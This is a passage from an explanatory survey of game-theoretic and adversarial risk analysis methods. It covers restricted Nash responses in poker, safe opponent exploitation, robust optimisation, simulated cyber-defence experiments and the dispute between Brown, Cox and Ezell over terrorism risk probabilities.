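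Their set contains every plan that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. It includes all ordinary computable plans and best responses to beliefs about the set. Leike and colleagues focused on players who don't know the game and use Thompson sampling, which means they draw one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, act on it for a while and then draw again. With beliefs over a suitable set of this kind, these players approach an approximate equilibrium.

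In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, found that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one for players who know the game and simply best-respond to their beliefs. They explain that their solution avoids Nachbar's theorem because the set contains some randomising plans but no deterministic version of them. It avoids Foster and Young's because payoffs can't vary over a continuous range and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

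So the grain-of-truth condition isn't contradictory, even for very large sets of plans. But all the players must use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify. The shared oracle looks much like the common prior in a Bayesian game, since it coordinates the players' beliefs before they have seen anything. Ordinary programs also can't compute the oracle. They can only produce successive guesses that approach the right answers, with no way to tell how close each guess is.

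### What a supported player needs

These theorems concern whether *both* players can learn to predict each other, whereas the attacker aims only to choose well himself. Foster and Young's theorem implies that at least one player fails to predict the other, but that player may be the defender. When she anticipated the attacker, one player predicted perfectly and the other never did. Gallego and colleagues' level-2 learner won a similarly one-sided contest, even though its model of the opponent was wrong in several respects.

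A forecast can also be useful without being correct. Banks and colleagues expect a player to know the required probabilities only approximately, and consider this enough for many applications. The attacker's forecast only needs to fall on the correct side of 0.75, but it has to do so for tonight, and a good estimate of her long-run frequency may not ensure that. If she responds to what he does, he should check whether his attacks succeed as often as his forecasts imply. An attacker who expects at least 0.75 every night and has gained nothing in 20 nights has strong evidence that she is anticipating him, even if his count of her guards looks accurate.

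Many contests are also too short for these results to apply directly. Kalai and Lehrer, Nachbar, and Foster and Young all describe games that never end, but a burglar may strike only once. A short contest also gives the defender little chance to discover how the attacker learns. Suppose she knows that he learns by counting, but not whether he started with parameters of 6 and 4 or of 3 and 2. Both give a forecast of 0.6, so she guards site 1 correctly for the first four nights. On the fifth night, the attacker with the weaker prior switches to site 2. Unless she is more than 75 per cent sure that he has the weaker prior, she will still be guarding site 1, and he gains 1. She learns from his switch which prior he has, and if he keeps to the same rule, he gains nothing more.

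## What a wrong opponent model costs

The attacker who counted guards gained nothing once the defender anticipated him, because every night he attacked only the site his forecast favoured. He could have protected himself by sometimes attacking the other site, but then he would have gained less whenever the forecast was right.

Suppose the attacker thinks the defender guards site 1 with probability 0.6, and he attacks it with probability *p*. Under that forecast, attacking site 1 is worth 1.2 to him and attacking site 2 is worth 0.6, so he expects 1.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), or 0.6 + 0.6*p*. If the forecast is wrong, he averages 1 − *p* against a defender who always guards site 1, and 3*p* against one who always guards site 2. When *p* is at least 1/4, his worst case is 1 − *p*.

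| Probability that he attacks site 1 | Gain if the forecast is right | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last column gives the strategy's exploitability, how far its worst case falls below the 0.75 that the equilibrium mix guarantees. Each extra 0.1 of exploitability raises his expected gain by 0.06.

That is worth doing only if he trusts the forecast enough. Suppose he thinks the forecast is right with probability *c*, and that otherwise she always guards site 1. His average is then *c*(0.6 + 0.6*p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*), which rises with *p* if *c* is above 0.625 and falls if *c* is below it. So he should always attack site 1 in the first case and use the equilibrium mix in the second.

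### Restricted responses

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) turns this calculation into a general method for zero-sum games, called the restricted Nash response. The player imagines an opponent who follows the forecast with probability *c* and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most, then finds an equilibrium of that modified game. Setting *c* to 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the forecast. Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any *c* above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the forecast. A player who wants to cap exploitability can therefore adjust *c* until the response reaches the cap.

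In the two-site game, the trade-off between profit and exploitability is linear, so the method jumps from the equilibrium mix to the best response as *c* passes 0.625. In poker the trade-off is strongly curved, and a player can remove most of the exploitability by giving up only a little profit.

Johanson and colleagues tested this on two-player limit Texas hold'em. To build a best response to a poker program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands, counted its choices in each type of situation and calculated the best reply to those frequencies. They also built a restricted response to each program, choosing *c* so that the response's exploitability was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on the same scale.

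The table gives the results for two of the opponents, A60 (a very weak program) and PsOpti4 (an early program that plays close to equilibrium). The columns for the other opponents give the average match results when the player has modelled the wrong program.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against the seven others | Against PsOpti4 | Against the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 | 36 | 59 |
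| Restricted response | 582 | 7 | 85 | 37 |
| Best response | 2,170 | −472 | 137 | −167 |

If the seven other opponents are equally likely, the restricted response to PsOpti4 is the best of the three when the chance of facing PsOpti4 is between about 31 and 80 per cent. For A60 the range is only 8 to 23 per cent. Above that range, the best response's gains when the model is right outweigh its losses when the model is wrong. A fairly doubtful forecast can therefore be worth acting on fully if the opponent it describes is weak enough.

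Restricted responses are also less affected by small errors in the opponent model. Two of the other programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 against S1239, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 against S1239, and the restricted response to S1239 won 111.

In a further test, an adaptive player chose among four ready-made responses according to how well each was doing. When these were restricted responses, it beat two unfamiliar programs by more than the near-equilibrium program did, but when they were best responses, it did poorly against both. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling consider players whose information about the opponent is inaccurate or incomplete, as an attacker's usually is after watching a guard for only a few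 nights.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A stricter approach, safe opponent exploitation, allows no exploitability at all. A player tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Jeary and Turrini (2023) define it this way in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, and Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) pursued the same aim earlier in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*.

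If the two-site game is played once, only the equilibrium mix is safe, so an attacker who plays safe gives up the whole 0.45 he hoped to gain from his forecast. Over several nights, he may be able to act on the forecast and still be safe. Suppose the defender can leave her guard at home, and does so on the first night while he is using the equilibrium mix. He averages 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 that night, which is 0.75 more than the value of the game. On the second night he can risk this surplus by following his forecast and attacking site 1 outright. Even if he gains nothing that night, he still averages 0.75 per night, the value of the game.

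If the defender always posts the guard at one of the sites, the attacker never gains such a surplus, because his mix earns exactly 0.75 whichever site she chooses. He therefore can't use safe exploitation to profit from her habits, however well he knows them.

Jeary and Turrini note that safe methods have worked in small games whose equilibrium strategies are known in advance but don't scale to games like no-limit Texas hold'em. In such games, even a player who isn't trying to exploit anyone uses a strategy that a perfect opponent could beat. Ge, Xu and colleagues therefore consider the traditional standard of safety too strict and propose an alternative called adaptation safety in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024).

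### Bounds instead of probabilities

Sometimes a player can put bounds on an input but not a probability distribution. For these cases, *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* (McLay, Rothschild and Guikema, 2012) combines level-k reasoning with robust optimisation, which chooses the act whose worst result within the bounds is best. The method builds on the level-k model in *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information* (Rothschild, McLay and Guikema, 2012), which also covers games where early moves are only partly visible.

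*Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2016) presents a robust analysis for an attacker who sees an unreliable signal of the defence. The analyst sets upper and lower bounds on the parameters that would otherwise need distributions, then calculates the result under the worst combination of values within those bounds.

The same idea applies to the two-site game. As before, a defender who is at level 0 with probability *z*, and otherwise at level 1 or 2, guards site 1 with probability 1 − *z*/2. If the attacker can say only that *z* lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the probability of a guard at site 1 lies between 0.65 and 0.8. Attacking site 1 is then worth at least 0.6 and attacking site 2 at least 0.65, so he should choose site 2 if he has to pick a single site. If he can randomise, the equilibrium mix is better, because it guarantees 0.75.

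The attacker can guarantee more than the equilibrium value only if his bounds exclude the threshold of 0.75. For example, if *z* is between 0.2 and 0.4, the probability of a guard at site 1 is at least 0.8, and attacking site 2 guarantees him 0.8. If his bounds are too wide to exclude the threshold, the method brings him back to equilibrium.

### The price of pessimism

Planning for the worst also has a cost, which a defender can easily overlook because she never sees what else she could have done with the money. Suppose one kind of attack would cost her 100 and another would cost her 20, and she can prevent only one of them. If she plans for the worst case, she prevents the first. But if the first has a probability of 1 per cent and the second 30 per cent, preventing the first saves her 1 on average, while preventing the second would have saved her 6.

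Combining several worst cases makes this more extreme. If five independent inputs each have a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as she assumes, the chance that all five are that bad is one in 100,000. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) argue that officials have a duty to consider such opportunity costs, and they call avoiding overreaction "by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure".

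In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) tested experimentally whether a wrong opponent model leads to worse results. They trained programs to attack and defend a simulated network of 50 computers. The attacker spread ransomware and won by controlling more than 80 per cent of the network. The defender won by removing the attacker or lasting to the end of the game.

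One defender trained against an attacker who could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours. The other, the pessimist, trained against an attacker who saw everything the defender saw. Galinkin and colleagues then ran 500 trials in each setting. The pessimist did worse on average in both, and it spent more of its actions on resetting computers, the most expensive option:

| Action | Cost | Pessimist | Other defender |
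|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a computer | 6 | 41.9% | 33.4% |
| Make a computer safe | 4 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| Reduce its vulnerability | 1.5 | 16.1% | 20.7% |
| Scan | 0.5 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 1.4% |

Overspending can explain only a small part of the gap, though. At these costs, the pessimist spent about 4.3 per action and the other defender about 4.0. Over a 500-step game, the difference adds up to about 170, while a win was worth 5,000.

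More likely, the pessimist trained badly. The other defender did better against the fully informed attacker, which would have been impossible if the pessimist had found the best reply to that attacker. Galinkin and colleagues report that the pessimist learned to limit its losses and stopped exploring ways to win, and that longer training made it worse. The experiment is good evidence against training a program only on an opponent who nearly always wins, but weaker evidence about a planner who can calculate the best worst-case defence.

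A defender who doesn't know how much the attacker knows can also work out a defence for each possibility and see whether they differ. Kouam and Rass (2026) do this in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*. They compare a fully informed attacker, which they treat as the worst case, with one who has only probabilities for where the detectors are and one who knows nothing about them.

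### Insurance against an imprecise attacker

A defender can also lose by assuming her opponent is more precise than he is. Suppose she guards site 1 with probability *q*, and the attacker knows *q* but not which site is guarded. His gains are still 3 and 1, but she would now lose 9 at site 1 and 1 at site 2. At *q* = 0.75 he is indifferent between the sites, but she would lose 0.75 on average if he attacked site 2 and 2.25 if he attacked site 1.

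Many models of such games assume that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers. Her expected loss is then 0.75, but it is 1.5 if he tosses a coin. Raising *q* to 0.8 makes site 2 clearly better for him, and raises her expected loss from an attack there by only 0.05.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues study this problem in *Beyond Best Response* (August 2026). Their defender places decoys on a simulated computer network, and the attacker knows the probability of a decoy at each machine. One of the defender's plans assumes that the attacker always picks the best target and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The other assumes quantal response, so the attacker might choose any of several similar targets.

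The quantal plan did better in all 144 cases, which covered six assumed and six true levels of precision in each of four versions of the game. In the main version, with 16 machines, its advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 and averaged 0.19. For comparison, either plan beat placing decoys at random by about 20.

The advantage was small in that version because the tied targets were almost equally bad for the defender. In another version, some tied targets were much worse for her than others. The plan that relied on favourable ties should have given her a utility of −63 but gave about −80, not much better than the −84 from random placement.

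Rahman and colleagues then kept the quantal plan fixed and tested it against 18 attackers, many of whom did not follow quantal response. It did better than the other plan against 12 and about equally well against two. It did worse against the other four, by 0.12 to 0.24, all of whom concentrated on a single best target. Its largest advantage, 1.08, came against an attacker who treated nearly equal targets as equal and then chose the one that hurt the defender most.

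The advantage of 46 to 175 per cent in the paper's abstract comes from a separate test of 25 settings. It is a percentage of a utility, so it depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. The differences in points are a better guide, and they suggest that the plan gives up little utility to guard against a wrong opponent model and sometimes gains a lot. All of these attackers were simulated, and the plan has not been tested against a person trying to defeat it.

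### The dispute over terrorism probabilities

A defender who moves money from guarding against an unlikely attack to guarding against a likely one may change which attack is likely. This problem was central to a dispute about how the United States government should assess terrorism. In 2010 Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers developed for accidents. Applied to terrorism, it multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the damage it would do. They saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and judging that of a natural disaster or an equipment failure.

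Brown and Cox replied that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can react to a risk assessment. Suppose that experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and that the attacker sees the ranking. If he avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, he chooses the middle one, and the ranking is wrong because he saw it. If he instead trusts the experts and tries whichever attack they think most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true because he followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

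Their main example doesn't require the attacker to see anything. He can try attack A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or attack B, with a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each. The obvious forecast is that he will choose B, so she should concentrate on B.

But he may do some research first. If he can find out whether B would work, he will choose B with probability 0.6 and fall back on A with probability 0.4. Brown and Cox calculate that concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000. They also consider an attacker who can research both plans and prefers A if both would work. These are the expected deaths in each case:

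| What he can research | She concentrates on B | She protects against both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both attacks | 342,000 | 144,000 |

With no defences, the expected deaths would be 720,000 if the attacker could research both, compared with 600,000 if he could research neither. When he can research both, he is less likely to attack, but every attack he launches succeeds. Brown and Cox nevertheless say that the risk is lowest in this case, since he gives up if neither would work.

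The example shows convincingly that a defender should consider what the attacker may learn. It doesn't show that she should stop forecasting, because the figure of 576,000 is an average over probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two attacks. If she thinks he can research either B or nothing, she should protect against both attacks when the chance of research is above 62.5 per cent. Brown and Cox prefer robust optimisation when the defender can't tell what the attacker knows. Under that approach, she would protect against both whatever the chance of research, even 1 per cent.

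The self-defeating ranking has a similar answer. The ranking gives each attack the same probability whatever the defender does, but she needs a separate forecast for each defence. Even separate forecasts don't help if the attacker also predicts her method and she cannot predict his.

Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the counterexample, but their point about knowledge goes too far. A defender can assign probabilities to what the attacker might have discovered without knowing what he did discover, as Brown and Cox do in their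 own example.

Brown and Cox's empirical evidence is harder to answer. They cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert political judgement, according to which experts' probabilities for what nations and leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell had pointed to a government crisis-prediction system that aimed for 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of it, which found that simple models could come close to that target largely by predicting that the last outcome would repeat. Such a model misses every outbreak of conflict, which is what a government most wants to predict. This evidence is a good reason to distrust direct forecasts, but robust optimisation also needs expert judgement, because someone has to decide which possibilities to include.

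According to Ríos Insua and colleagues, a 2008 review for the US National Academies, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, judged event trees and similar tools inadequate because they don't account for the attacker's intentions. The review also doubted game theory's assumption of common knowledge and noted that decision analysts have trouble forecasting what an adversary will do.

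*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares event trees, decision trees, game theory and combined methods on the same problem, screening shipping containers for radiological materials. Ríos Insua and colleagues report that Merrick and Parnell commented favourably on adversarial risk analysis. That method meets the review's objection to event trees, but a comparison on an illustrative problem can't show which method best predicts what real attackers do.

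### Testing a recommendation

Any forecast of the opponent's behaviour may be wrong, so the player should find out which errors would change the recommended act. Ríos Insua and colleagues focus on the inputs that describe the opponent, because the player's own values and beliefs are easier to establish. They suggest varying those inputs and checking how much the forecast, the best act and its expected utility change. They consider the change in expected utility the most important.

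They illustrate this with an organisation planning a trip. It can take a safe route at a cost of 100,000, or a dangerous route with or without protection, which costs 50,000. An attacker sees its choice and decides whether to strike. The analysis has these steps:

1. They solve the game as if the organisation knew the attacker's values and beliefs exactly. The best choice is the safe route.
2. They vary those inputs within plausible ranges. In 1,000 draws, the best choice is the protected route 45 per cent of the time, the unprotected one 24 per cent and the safe one 31 per cent, so the first answer isn't robust.
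3. They put distributions on the inputs and derive a forecast. The attacker strikes with probability 0.41 if the organisation has protection and 0.76 if it doesn't. The expected utilities are −14.7 for the protected route, −81.2 for the unprotected one and −20.1 for the safe one, so the organisation should take the protected route.
4. They vary the shapes of the distributions 100 times. The protected route is best every time.

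The last test is much easier to pass than the one in step 2 because it keeps the same ranges and changes only the probabilities of the values within them. In the two-site game, slightly shifting the range for the defender's loss raised the forecast from 0.725 to 0.788 and reversed the advice.

A more informative test is how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the choice of route. From their figures, the protected route is better than the safe one if its probability of attack is below 0.62. The forecast is 0.41, so it could be too low by 0.2, a fairly large error, without changing the choice.

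The changing answers in step 2 still show what information about the attacker would be worth. If the organisation could learn his values and beliefs before choosing, its expected utility would rise from −14.7 to about −8.5. Given its attitude to risk, that gain is worth about 18,000 in money, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for reliable intelligence.

Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan used sensitivity analysis with a simple decision tree to assess defences against shoulder-launched missiles, but Rios and Rios Insua warn that it may require too much computation in complex problems. Finding the threshold first usually saves effort, since the analyst then needs to vary only the inputs that could move the forecast across it.

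If the recommended act changes within the plausible range and no more information is available, Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest minimising the maximum regret. Regret is how much less a player gets from an act than from the best act for the true inputs. Suppose again that the probability of a guard at site 1 is somewhere between 0.65 and 0.8:

| Attack | Value at 0.65 | Value at 0.8 | Worst value | Largest regret |
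|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Site 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Robust optimisation favours site 2, which has the better worst-case value, while minimum regret favours site 1. If the attacker can randomise, attacking site 1 two times in three reduces his largest regret to 0.13. He has to decide whether he cares more about a guaranteed gain or missed opportunities. Either way, Ríos Insua and colleagues say the analyst should warn him that the recommendation isn't robust.
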